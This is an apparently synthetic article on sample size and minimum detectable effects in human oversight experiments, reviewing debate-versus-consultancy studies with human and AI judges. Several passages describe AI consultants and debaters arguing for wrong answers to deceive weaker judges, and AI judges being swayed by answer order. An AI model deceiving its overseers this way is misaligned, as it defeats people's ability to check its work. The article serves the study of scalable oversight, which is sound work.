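# Minimum detectable effects in small human oversight experiments

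## How sample size limits what an oversight experiment can detect

Human oversight of AI means people checking what AI systems produce, such as whether an answer is true, a program works, or an agent did the task its user gave it. This gets harder as the systems take on work that the checker could not do alone, so researchers have proposed methods to help. To test a method, they have some people judge AI work with it and others without it, then compare how often each group is right.

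Many of these experiments are small because human time is expensive, and expert time more so. A judgement that requires reading the record of a long agent episode (one run of an AI agent on a task of many steps) can take hours, so a study may collect only tens of judgements. A study that small can detect a very large improvement but will usually miss a modest one. A study's power is the probability that it gives a statistically significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is the smallest true difference between two conditions that a study of a given size can detect with a chosen power, here 80%.

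### The standard experiment

The researchers start with questions whose answers they already know, or pieces of AI work they already know to be correct or incorrect. They recruit judges who know less, such as people who have not read the passage a question is about or who lack the expertise to check a claim directly. Each judge decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is, and the researchers mark the decision against the key. Judges work under one of two conditions, for example with or without an assistant. The outcome is accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, and the effect of the method is the difference in accuracy between the conditions, in percentage points. A rise from 60% to 70% is an effect of ten points.

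In debate, two experts or AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert or AI system argues for a single answer, usually the wrong one in half the cases, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Assisted judging is a broader category in which an AI gives the judge search results, evidence, critiques or a suggested verdict. A well-known debate experiment found 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, a gain of ten percentage points.

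### From noise to a sample size

A decision is right or wrong, 1 or 0. If the true accuracy in a condition is p, a single decision has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n independent decisions has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent averages add. So with n judgements in each condition, accuracy p1 in the baseline condition and p2 with the method, the standard error of the difference (the typical distance by which chance moves the observed difference away from the true one) is

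√{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}

By convention a difference is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if the method does nothing. To cross that line with 80% probability, the true difference has to sit another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. That makes 2.80 standard errors in all. Set p2 − p1 equal to 2.80 standard errors, square both sides and solve for n:

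n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the same formula for comparing any two averages, and notes that the usual error rates (5% for false positives, 20% for misses) reflect a greater worry about false positives. Medical researchers routinely use the version for two percentages. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used it to plan a survey, assuming that 12.3% of samples in one group and 28.2% in the other would fail quality tests, and calculated that each group needed 97 samples.

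The bracket in the numerator is the noise. Each of its two terms is largest at 50% accuracy, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The denominator is the square of the gain, so detecting half the gain requires about four times the sample. From a baseline of 60%, detecting a ten-point gain requires 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01, or 353 judgements per condition, while detecting a five-point gain requires 1,467.

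Usually, though, the budget fixes n and the open question is what the study could detect. Write d for the gain p2 − p1. With p1 at 0.6 the bracket becomes 0.24 + (0.6 + d)(0.4 − d), which is 0.48 − 0.2d − d², and the formula turns into a quadratic equation in d:

(n/7.84 + 1)d² + 0.2d − 0.48 = 0

For n = 30 the first coefficient is 3.827 + 1 = 4.827, and the positive root is

d = [−0.2 + √(0.04 + 4 × 4.827 × 0.48)] / (2 × 4.827) = (−0.2 + 3.051) / 9.654 = 0.295

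or about 30 points. The same steps for other sample sizes give:

| Independent judgements per condition | MDE from a 60% baseline | Accuracy the method must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34 points | 94% |
| 30 | 30 points | 90% |
| 50 | 24 points | 84% |
| 100 | 18 points | 78% |

With 30 judgements per condition, a method has to raise judges' accuracy from 60% to 90% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The MDE depends somewhat on the baseline. It is 32 points from a baseline of 50% and 23 points from 75%, though in the second case the method would have to bring judges to 98%.

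The figures for the smallest samples are approximate. *Statistical primer* gives a common variant of the formula that uses the average of the two accuracies in part of the calculation. With 30 per condition, that variant gives 31 points, while the version above gives 30. Gan considers the normal approximation suitable from about 30 per group, so the row for 20 is outside that range.

Sources disagree about which gain a planner should put into the formula. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the smallest improvement that would change the decision, written down before the results arrive. If the budget is too small to detect that improvement, the planner should narrow the claim or withhold the verdict. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, are wary of this approach because the smallest gain that matters can be much larger than any likely gain.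 A study with ample power to detect a 20-point improvement has little if the true improvement is five points. They want the assumed effect to come from earlier literature, not the study's own early data. A planner can follow both pieces of advice by computing the minimum detectable effect first, then asking separately whether an effect that large is useful and whether it is believable.

Language model researchers were fairly late to adopt calculations like these, and small samples were already common by 2019. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, collected 117 comparisons by human raters from 41 papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations with the rater and item variation typical of the datasets they examined, that design lacked adequate power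 unless two systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure does not carry over directly to oversight experiments, because the raters scored the quality of text instead of judging right and wrong.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose a trial with 30 judgements per condition finds 75% accuracy in both. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25/30) = 0.112, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that on either side of zero, or about ±22 points. The method could plausibly raise or lower accuracy by 20 points, so it would be a mistake to report that it has no effect.

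In a trial where 18 of 30 judgements are right without the method and 24 of 30 are right with it, the observed gain is 20 points, twice the debate gain above. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to +43 points, which includes zero, so the result is not significant. If the true accuracies are 60% and 80%, a trial of this size has about 41% power, so a non-significant result is more likely than not.

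Calculating power after the study from the observed difference does not help either. Gan points out that this figure follows mathematically from the p-value and the sample size, so it adds almost nothing to them. A study with a non-significant result will nearly always appear to have had low power.

An equivalence test can support a claim of "no effect worth having". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. The researchers first state the range of differences they would consider negligible, say ten points either way. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that the true difference lies above the range and one against the hypothesis that it lies below. If both tests reject at the 5% level, they may conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval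 for the difference to lie inside the range.

For the trial with 75% in both conditions, the 90% interval is about ±18 points, so the trial fails to show equivalence within ten points even though the observed difference is zero. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the two conditions truly are equal, the ten-point bound has to be 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors from zero, where 1.282 leaves a 10% risk of failure on each side. This requires about 322 judgements per condition, close to the 353 needed to detect a ten-point gain from 60%. Small studies therefore can't reliably detect effects of this size or rule them out.

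### When a small study does reach significance

Gelman and Carlin argue that a significant result from a small study is untrustworthy, and that reaching significance despite the small sample does not make it more impressive. They propose that researchers take a plausible true effect from outside the study, imagine repeating the study many times with the same standard error, and calculate the wrong-sign rate and the exaggeration ratio alongside the power. The wrong-sign rate, or Type S error, is the share of significant repetitions whose estimate points in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

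Gelman and Carlin discuss a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different points of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls suggested that voters shift very little during a campaign, so they took two points as the largest plausible difference. If the true difference was two points, the study had 6% power, a significant result had a 24% chance of having the wrong sign, and significant estimates overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average.

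The same calculation for an oversight experiment with 30 independent judgements per condition and a baseline of 60% gives:

| True gain | Power | Wrong-sign rate | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 13% | 5.9 |
| 10 points | 13% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 20 points | 41% | under 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 30 points | 82% | practically zero | 1.1 |

When the true gain is ten points, the standard error is about 12, so an estimate is significant only if it exceeds 24 points. Every significant estimate is therefore at least 2.4 times the true gain, and the average one is three times as large. Anyone who uses such a published estimate to plan the next study will make that study far too small.

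Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, checked this pattern in simulated clinical trials. At 20% power, the exaggeration ratio was 2.35 and the wrong-sign rate was 0.5%. Of the significant estimates with the correct sign, 57% were more than double the true effect, and fewer than 1% were within 25% of it. They also point out that the ratio averages absolute values, so at low power it exceeds 1 even without filtering for significance, and part of the apparent exaggeration does not come from the filter. Their alternative measure, which keeps the signs, still gives 2.12 at the same power.

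Other statisticians object more strongly. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls the wrong-sign rate conceptually incoherent and says it adds nothing to the ordinary error rate of a one-sided test. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, the journal version of the criticism, recommends testing against a minimum effect and reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant. Gelman replied beneath Lakens's post that he still recommends the calculations for designing studies, although he seldom uses them himself because he seldom selects results by significance. The dispute matters little for planning an oversight trial. The critical effect size in the example is 24 points, and a reader who knows that the true gain is unlikely to exceed ten can draw the same conclusion from it as from a ratio of 3.0. The critical effect size is also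 more practical because it requires only a rough idea of the accuracies and no firm guess about the gain.

### Related judgements

Everything so far assumes independent judgements, which oversight experiments rarely have. One judge usually makes many decisions, and some judges are more accurate than others, so two decisions by the same judge are more alike than two by different judges. Decisions by different judges about the same item are also more alike, because a question that is hard for one judge tends to be hard for the others.

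Let each judge make m decisions, and let ρ be the correlation between two decisions by the same judge. The variance of a judge's total is then m times the variance of a single decision, plus a further m(m − 1)ρ times it for the pairs of decisions that move together. Compared with m independent decisions, the variance has grown by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This is the design effect. Dividing the number of judgements by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information.

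Suppose a study has ten judges per condition and each makes twelve decisions, giving 120 judgements per condition. If these were independent, the MDE would be 17 points from a 60% baseline. But with ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the effective sample size is 37.5 and the MDE is 27 points. Longer sessions would help little, because as m grows the effective sample size approaches the number of judges divided by ρ. That ceiling is 50 here, and it would be 10 if ρ were 1.

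The correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without it on automated tests of language models, where several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3, so the test provides as much information as roughly 1,030 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. The ratio varies too much between tests for a rule of thumb, so an experimenter has to estimate the correlation from data.

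Adding judges to the same item helps only to a limited extent. In one of Miller's worked examples, a test of 198 questions has an MDE of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Repetition averages out the randomness within each question but not the luck of which questions the researchers happened to pick, which is considerable with only 30 episodes.

A better remedy for differences between people is to have every judge work under both conditions, on different items. Subtracting each judge's accuracy without the method from their accuracy with it cancels whatever the judge brings to both conditions, such as general skill or carefulness. In the example above, ten judges could each make twelve decisions with the method and twelve without, for the same total of 240 decisions that twenty judges made before. If overall skill is the only source of the correlation, the factor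 3.2 falls to 1 − ρ, or 0.8, and the MDE drops from 27 points to 15.

That is close to the best case, because the subtraction removes differences in skill between judges only if the method helps every judge about equally. If it helps some a lot and others not at all, that variation stays in the result, and ten judges are too few to estimate it well. Judges also improve with practice and get tired, so the researchers have to vary which condition comes first.

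### Which interval to trust

The 1.96 in these calculations relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. Researchers disagree about how many observations are enough. For language model tests with a large number of questions, Miller recommends calculating intervals this way, as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and considers resampling methods such as the bootstrap unnecessary unless the design is complicated. One of Miller's examples, however, is a coding test with 164 questions.

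Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, reject confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. The correction Miller recommends for related questions did not fix this in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian intervals or, for a single percentage, the Wilson interval, which takes one line of code. They decline to name a sample size at which intervals based on the central limit theorem become safe.

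The simulations are convincing on this narrow question, and the remedy is easy to apply. The problem is easy to reproduce at the sample sizes typical of oversight work. If 27 of 30 judgements are right, the normal interval runs from 79% to an impossible 101%, while the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. If all 30 are right, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval starts at 89%. The MDE calculation assumes 90% accuracy, or 27 out of 30, for a successful method with 30 judgements per condition, so it relies on the normal approximation where that approximation is weak. The table of MDEs is still accurate enough to distinguish a feasible study from a hopeless one, but the true MDE is likely to be a few percentage points higher for a study that plans to analyse its data with a cautious exact test.

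The choice of method matters less near the middle of the scale. For two conditions at 75% with 30 judgements each, the normal interval for the difference is ±22 points, and one built from Wilson intervals is ±21.

An exact interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve, and a recent pilot with 20 observations provides an example. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one company's coding agent complete development tasks on a real codebase and another company's agent review each answer. They counted a review as useful if it contained a material finding, meaning one that would substantively improve correctness, safety or something of similar importance. Eight of the 20 reviews did. Because AI models reviewed the answers and an AI adjudicator decided which findings were material, the pilot measures how often AI review finds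 something material and does not measure human accuracy.

If 8 out of 20 reviews contain a material finding, the 95% exact interval for the true rate runs from 19.1% to 63.9%. At a true rate of 19.1%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more material findings only 2.5% of the time, and at 63.9%, it would contain eight or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals of this kind too wide. The Wilson interval is narrower, at 21.9% to 61.3%, and the normal interval is 18.5% to 61.5%. Under all three, the true rate could be a quarter of reviews or more than half.

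In the pilot, two of ten reviews had a material finding when Anthropic's Claude reviewed the work of OpenAI's Codex, and six of ten did when Codex reviewed Claude. Xu and Chen do not treat this as a ranking, because the tasks and their order differed between the two halves and the adjudicator was itself a Claude model. The sample is also too small to support a ranking. With ten reviews on each side, Fisher's exact test gives the 40-point gap a p-value of 0.17.

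## Debates over reading-comprehension questions, 2022 to 2024

Four experiments on debate drew their questions from the same pool. The first two found no benefit. In the third, accuracy rose from 74% to 84%, the best-known gain from debate. The fourth found a gain of either 10 or 28 percentage points, depending on the baseline. Repeating one of these results requires anywhere from 35 to more than 250 judgements per condition.

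### A story the judge has not read

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) describes the shared pool, 6,737 questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Twenty-two hired writers read the texts in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Five people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and another three to five read the whole text with no time limit.

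A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the unhurried readers settled on an answer. About half the questions, 3,360, are hard. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to new readers with unlimited time, the majority vote of three readers was right on 89.1% of the hard ones.

All four debate experiments reduce each question to two answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters, who are people or AI systems, have the whole story, while the judge either never sees it or gets at most a few minutes with it. This difference in access stands in for the gap between an AI system and a person who cannot check its work. It is a narrow kind of gap, because the judge would understand the story if they could read it.

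### Written arguments without a benefit

The first experiment tested the simplest possible debate, one written argument for each answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. The writers read the stories and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. The arguments for the two answers were written independently, so neither replied to the other.

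The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They saw the story alone, with both sides' extracts, or with the extracts and arguments. Workers alternated between these three conditions and never saw the same question twice. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

Workers answered more accurately with the extracts, but adding the arguments did not help. In the largest group of questions, about half of the total, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. In the two smaller groups, adding arguments to the extracts lowered accuracy by 2.8 and 4.6 points. Across all the questions, adding arguments lowered accuracy by two to three points.

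Parrish and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the size of the study allows an estimate. They released arguments for 1,472 questions, which at three judges per question means about 4,400 judgements per condition. Suppose, cautiously, that three judgements about one question carry no more information than a single judgement. The standard error of the difference is then

√[(0.73 × 0.27 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 1,472] = 0.017

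and the 95% interval extends about 3.2 points either way, from roughly −6 to +1. The experiment therefore excludes a benefit of more than a point or two from this kind of argument.

Lack of time does not seem to explain the result. Half the workers who saw arguments had answered within 57 seconds, and in a pilot, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference. Superficial features did sway the workers, who chose an argument's side about 1.2 points more often for every ten extra words it contained and 4.2 points more often for every extra extract. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some of them after finding them too misleading.

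Debate is supposed to work through rebuttal, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the same team hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of 32 people who had taken part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw only the story and the extracts.

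Without arguments, the judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time at both stages. With arguments, they did so 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the rebuttals. An analysis of variance that excluded abstentions showed no significant effect of the arguments. Under a second pay scheme that gave judges more reason to abstain when unsure, they were wrong about equally often with arguments (13.3%) and without (13.7%).

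This second study has no published confidence interval or count of judgements, so the benefit it rules out depends on how many judgements we assume. After the rebuttals, judges did 2.6 points worse with arguments than without. With 200 independent judgements per condition, the 95% interval would run from about −11 to +6 points, and with 1,000 from about −6 to +1. The interval would include a ten-point benefit only if each condition had fewer than about 95 independent judgements. The real number was probably well above that, since the researchers modelled the bonuses on 200 responses. But there were only sixteen judges, and if arguments helped some of them and misled others, the true interval is wider than these figures.

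Poor writing does not obviously explain the result either. The researchers read four of the stories and scored every argument and rebuttal on them from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one. The averages were all above 7.

Samuel Bowman worked on the QuALITY dataset and on all four debate experiments. His group published its two null results before the positive ones, which makes it less likely that the later gains are chance results selected from many unpublished failures.

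### Skilled debaters against a single consultant

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) kept the same questions but changed nearly everything else. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. When judging, they did not see the story.

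In a debate, the judge first gave a probability for each answer. The two debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time and took turns after that. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge could ask questions and update the probabilities, then continue or stop. Consultancy worked the same way, except that the single expert had twice the space per turn, so that the judge could see as much text per round as in a debate.

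The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The logarithm rewards judges for stating their true beliefs, and the penalty discourages long sessions.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The published breakdown of errors is consistent with 24 wrong judgements in debate and 25 in consultancy, so the counts are 130 of 154 and 71 of 96, and the exact gap is 10.5 points. Its standard error is

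√(0.844 × 0.156/154 + 0.740 × 0.260/96) = 0.053

and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. Michael and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04. Their test pools the two groups to estimate the noise, which makes the standard error slightly smaller than the one above and puts the result just inside the conventional limit. If one of the 130 correct debate judgements had been wrong, the same test would have given 0.06.

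A planner should not read this as firm evidence for a gain of ten points. If the true accuracies are exactly 74% and 84%, a study with these group sizes has 46% power, so an identical repeat would fail to reach significance slightly more often than it succeeded. The minimum detectable effect for this design is between 14 and 15 points. With equal groups, detecting a rise from 74% to 84% with 80% power requires

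7.84 × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.10² = 256.2

or 257 judgements per condition, against the 154 and 96 that the researchers had.

The estimate may also be too high. If the true gain were ten points, significant results from a study like this one would overstate it by a factor of about 1.5 on average. If it were five points, only about 15% of such studies would reach significance, and those would overstate the gain by a factor of 2.7. A cautious planner might assume a gain of seven points, which requires 555 judgements per condition.

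The same sessions showed a much clearer difference in length. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies four (p < 0.0001). 	The number of rounds is a much less noisy outcome than whether a judgement is correct, and it varied little from one debate to the next, so 250 sessions were more than enough to detect the difference.

#### The comparison with AI debaters

Michael and colleagues also replaced the human experts with GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and kept the human judges. The judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. The 95% interval on the difference (debate minus consultancy) runs from about −15 to +10 points, which includes zero and barely excludes the gain that the human debaters produced.

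The researchers read the four accuracies as evidence that debate improves with more skilled experts while consultancy gets worse. That claim depends on the change in debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 10.5 points with human experts and −2.1 points with AI experts, a difference of 12.6 points. The standard error of that difference is 8.3 points, because it combines the noise from all four conditions, and the p-value is about 0.13. The claim may well be right, but these accuracies do not establish it.

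The transcripts give it some independent support. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as densely as the human experts did, and in debates 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

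#### Problems with the comparison

The researchers did not fully randomise sessions between conditions. They collected data from February to August 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added the AI debaters in July, and the group of participants changed over those months. When consultancies began, the participants had months of experience with human debates but were still learning how to question a lone consultant, which could have made consultancy look worse than it is.

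Another problem is that some judgements are related, since there were on average 2.9 human debates per story and about 1.5 per question, and the same few people judged repeatedly. The study's appendix examines both issues. If the choice of story largely decided the outcome, results would vary much less within a story than overall. For debates, however, the variance was 0.15 within stories and 0.13 overall, and for consultancies it was 0.19 and 0.20. These estimates are rough because there were only two or three sessions per story, but groups that small cannot inflate the standard error by much.

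The researchers fitted a mixed-effects logistic model, which estimates the gap between conditions while allowing judges to differ in skill. It put the typical judge's accuracy at about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy, with a p-value of 0.0487. The gap is still significant at the 5% level, by as thin a margin as before. The model does not adjust for date, practice, or who was debating.

The study gives a rough estimate of how much judges differ, which affects the sample size a repeat would need. On the log-odds scale, the variance between judges was 0.2 in debate and 0.5 in consultancy. Multiplying by p(1 − p) gives the approximate correlation between two decisions by the same judge, about 0.03 in debate and 0.10 in consultancy. If separate groups of judges handled the two conditions and each judge made twelve decisions, the design effects would be about 1.3 and 2.1, and the requirement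 would rise from 257 judgements per condition to about 450. Having every judge work under both conditions would avoid much of this increase.

### AI debaters and two baselines

The fourth experiment, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), was larger and better balanced. The expert was GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For each turn it wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a second copy that had not read the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

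The researchers trained 30 paid workers and kept 21 as judges, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Each judge worked under all four combinations of debate or consultancy with a fixed or interactive transcript. With a fixed transcript, they read the finished exchange, and with an interactive one, they questioned the AI experts between rounds. The researchers also rotated which questions fell under which combination. This design removes most of the weaknesses of the previous comparison because it spread skilled judges and easy questions evenly over the conditions.

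Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, with 161 errors in 953 judgements overall. The gap was significant with fixed transcripts (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant with interactive ones (p = 0.048). If the judgements were independent, with about 476 on each side, the 95% interval on the gain would run from about 5 to 15 points. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 78% to 88% requires 218 judgements per condition. The experiment had roughly 240 for each combination of protocol and transcript type, so even the separate comparisons for fixed and interactive transcripts were adequately powered for a ten-point gain.

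Forty-seven questions are still a small sample, however many people answer them. The project's earlier rounds offer better reassurance. In those rounds, the judges answered seven smaller batches of new questions while the researchers adjusted the models and instructions. Accuracy in debates over fixed transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across all the batches, and debate beat consultancy in every batch that included both.

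The figure that usually represents this study is a different one, the rise from 60% to 88%. The 60% is the accuracy of judges who saw only the question and the two answers, with no transcript at all. For that gain the formula gives

7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.28² = 34.6

or 35 judgements per condition.

This 28-point gain did not come from a randomised comparison. Khan and colleagues ran the naive baseline separately, after the main test had begun, with 480 judgements on 24 other questions. Twenty people guessing at one question will often lean the same way because one answer sounds more plausible, so the 60% baseline is less certain than it would be with 480 independent judgements. The gain is still real, because its interval would run from about 6 to 50 points even if all the judgements on a question carried no more information than one.

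A sample of 35 judgements per condition is too small for a study with a tougher baseline. If debate raises accuracy from 78% to 88%, a study of that size has about a 20% chance of detecting the improvement, even if it uses the same method, judges and transcripts and changes only the baseline.

### What separates the results

| Comparison | Accuracy | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | Judgements per condition to detect the gain again |
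|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn: arguments added to extracts | about 71% against 73% | −2 to −3 points | −6 to +1 | no gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns: arguments added to extracts | 72% against 75% | −3 points | no judgement count published | no gain |
| Michael and colleagues: human debate against human consultancy | 84% against 74% | +10 points | 0 to +21 | 257 |
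| Michael and colleagues: AI debate against AI consultancy | 78% against 80% | −2 points | −15 to +10 | no gain |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debate against AI consultancy | 88% against 78% | +10 points | +5 to +15 | 218 |
| Khan and colleagues: AI debate against no transcript | 88% against 60% | +28 points | +6 to +50 at worst | 35 |

The intervals for the one-turn study and for the comparison with no transcript account for several people judging the same question. The other three intervals treat judgements as independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

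Access to the story explains much of the pattern. Before any debate, judges who could see the story and the extracts were right about three-quarters of the time, while judges who had only the question were right 60% of the time. Debate gives the second group information they couldn't otherwise get. Khan and colleagues also tested debate with AI judges on general knowledge and reasoning tests, where the judge wasn't missing any information. On nine of ten tests, debate with GPT-4 as both debater and judge did worse than letting GPT-4 answer directly. Debate also didn't help Claude 2, a weaker judge.

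Much of the benefit may come from the evidence rather than the arguments. In the one-turn study, human judges did better with extracts alone than with extracts and arguments. Khan and colleagues found the same with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, which was most accurate with verified quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. It is much easier for a dishonest expert to invent a story around the facts than to find real sentences that support a falsehood. Neither of the studies with positive results gave human judges the quotations without the arguments, so the contribution of debate itself is still uncertain.

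The quality of the debaters probably matters too, though the evidence is uneven. The best evidence comes from a tournament in which Khan and colleagues had 20 versions of AI debaters debate one another before an AI judge. Debates between more persuasive versions led to more accurate verdicts, while in consultancy more persuasive versions led to less accurate ones. In a further test with human judges, debates between weaker models led to lower accuracy than debates between GPT-4 models, but the questions were different. In both positive studies, judges of debates often erred because the honest debater overlooked the best evidence, which a better debater would have found.

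Michael and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies failed partly because the debates were short and the judges could not ask questions. Later results only partly support this. Judges in the fourth experiment were exactly as accurate with fixed transcripts as when they could question the debaters, so interaction does not seem necessary. Three rounds may be better than one or two, but no experiment with human judges varied only the number of rounds.

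The baseline is the easiest of these influences to overlook. Consultancy is hard for the judge because the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time and tries to hide it. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, judges were right about 60% of the time with a dishonest consultant, which implies roughly 88% with an honest one. If only one consultant in five had argued for the wrong answer and the judges had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 82%. Debate's advantage would have shrunk from ten points to about two, and detecting it would take thousands of judgements per condition. An AI assistant in ordinary use is usually right more than half the time, so debate's gain over such an assistant should be smaller than its gain over consultancy in these studies.

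### Later evidence from AI judges

All four experiments are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of AI debate, because GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo are several generations old and a current model would debate better and lie more convincingly. The experimental design is still useful, and the results give some idea of how large a gain can be.

Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how far the positive results extended. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they ran debate and consultancy on nine tasks with 128 questions each. The tasks included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. They used weaker AI models instead of humans as judges, which let them collect far more judgements than any human study could.

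Debate beat consultancy on every task, so that finding does not depend on QuALITY. But Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline, for the reason given above, and also compared debate with a judge who answers alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it did not beat giving the judge the text. It had little or no advantage over answering alone when no text was hidden and the judge was weaker than the debaters. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than the earlier work had suggested.

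They also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use an assistant. A lone consultant then convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one. A study that reports only overall accuracy could miss this, because the two changes partly cancel. The net change in accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong.

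AI judges have faults that human judges may not share. In the fourth experiment, the AI judges were overconfident, while the human judges were slightly underconfident, and swapping the order of the answers could change the AI judges' verdict. These later results therefore give reason to expect smaller gains from debate with human judges when no text is hidden, but they do not measure those gains directly. Because the questions were about obscure stories, the judge started within five points of even odds in 91% of the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran. The experiment therefore could not show how debate affects people who already hold a belief about the answer, as they do in later experiments on contested claims.

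## Debates over contested factual claims, 2025 and 2026

People who check claims about vaccines or nuclear fusion often have an opinion before they start. Two later experiments therefore asked each judge for an answer before any AI argued, and again afterwards. Both found that people were more often right after a debate. The size of the gain depends heavily on what debate is compared with. For one group of judges in the first experiment, changing the comparison raises the sample needed to repeat the experiment from about 154 judgements per condition to about 720.

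### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They surveyed 650 people about the pandemic and selected 68, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

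The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, including one about whether men often develop more antibodies than women. In each session, a judge marked a claim true or false, gave a confidence rating, went through three rounds with the AI, and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, and the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. The AI systems could cite web sources that the researchers had collected, including misinformation that supported the false side. A session took about 11 minutes, and each protocol produced 448 usable sessions.

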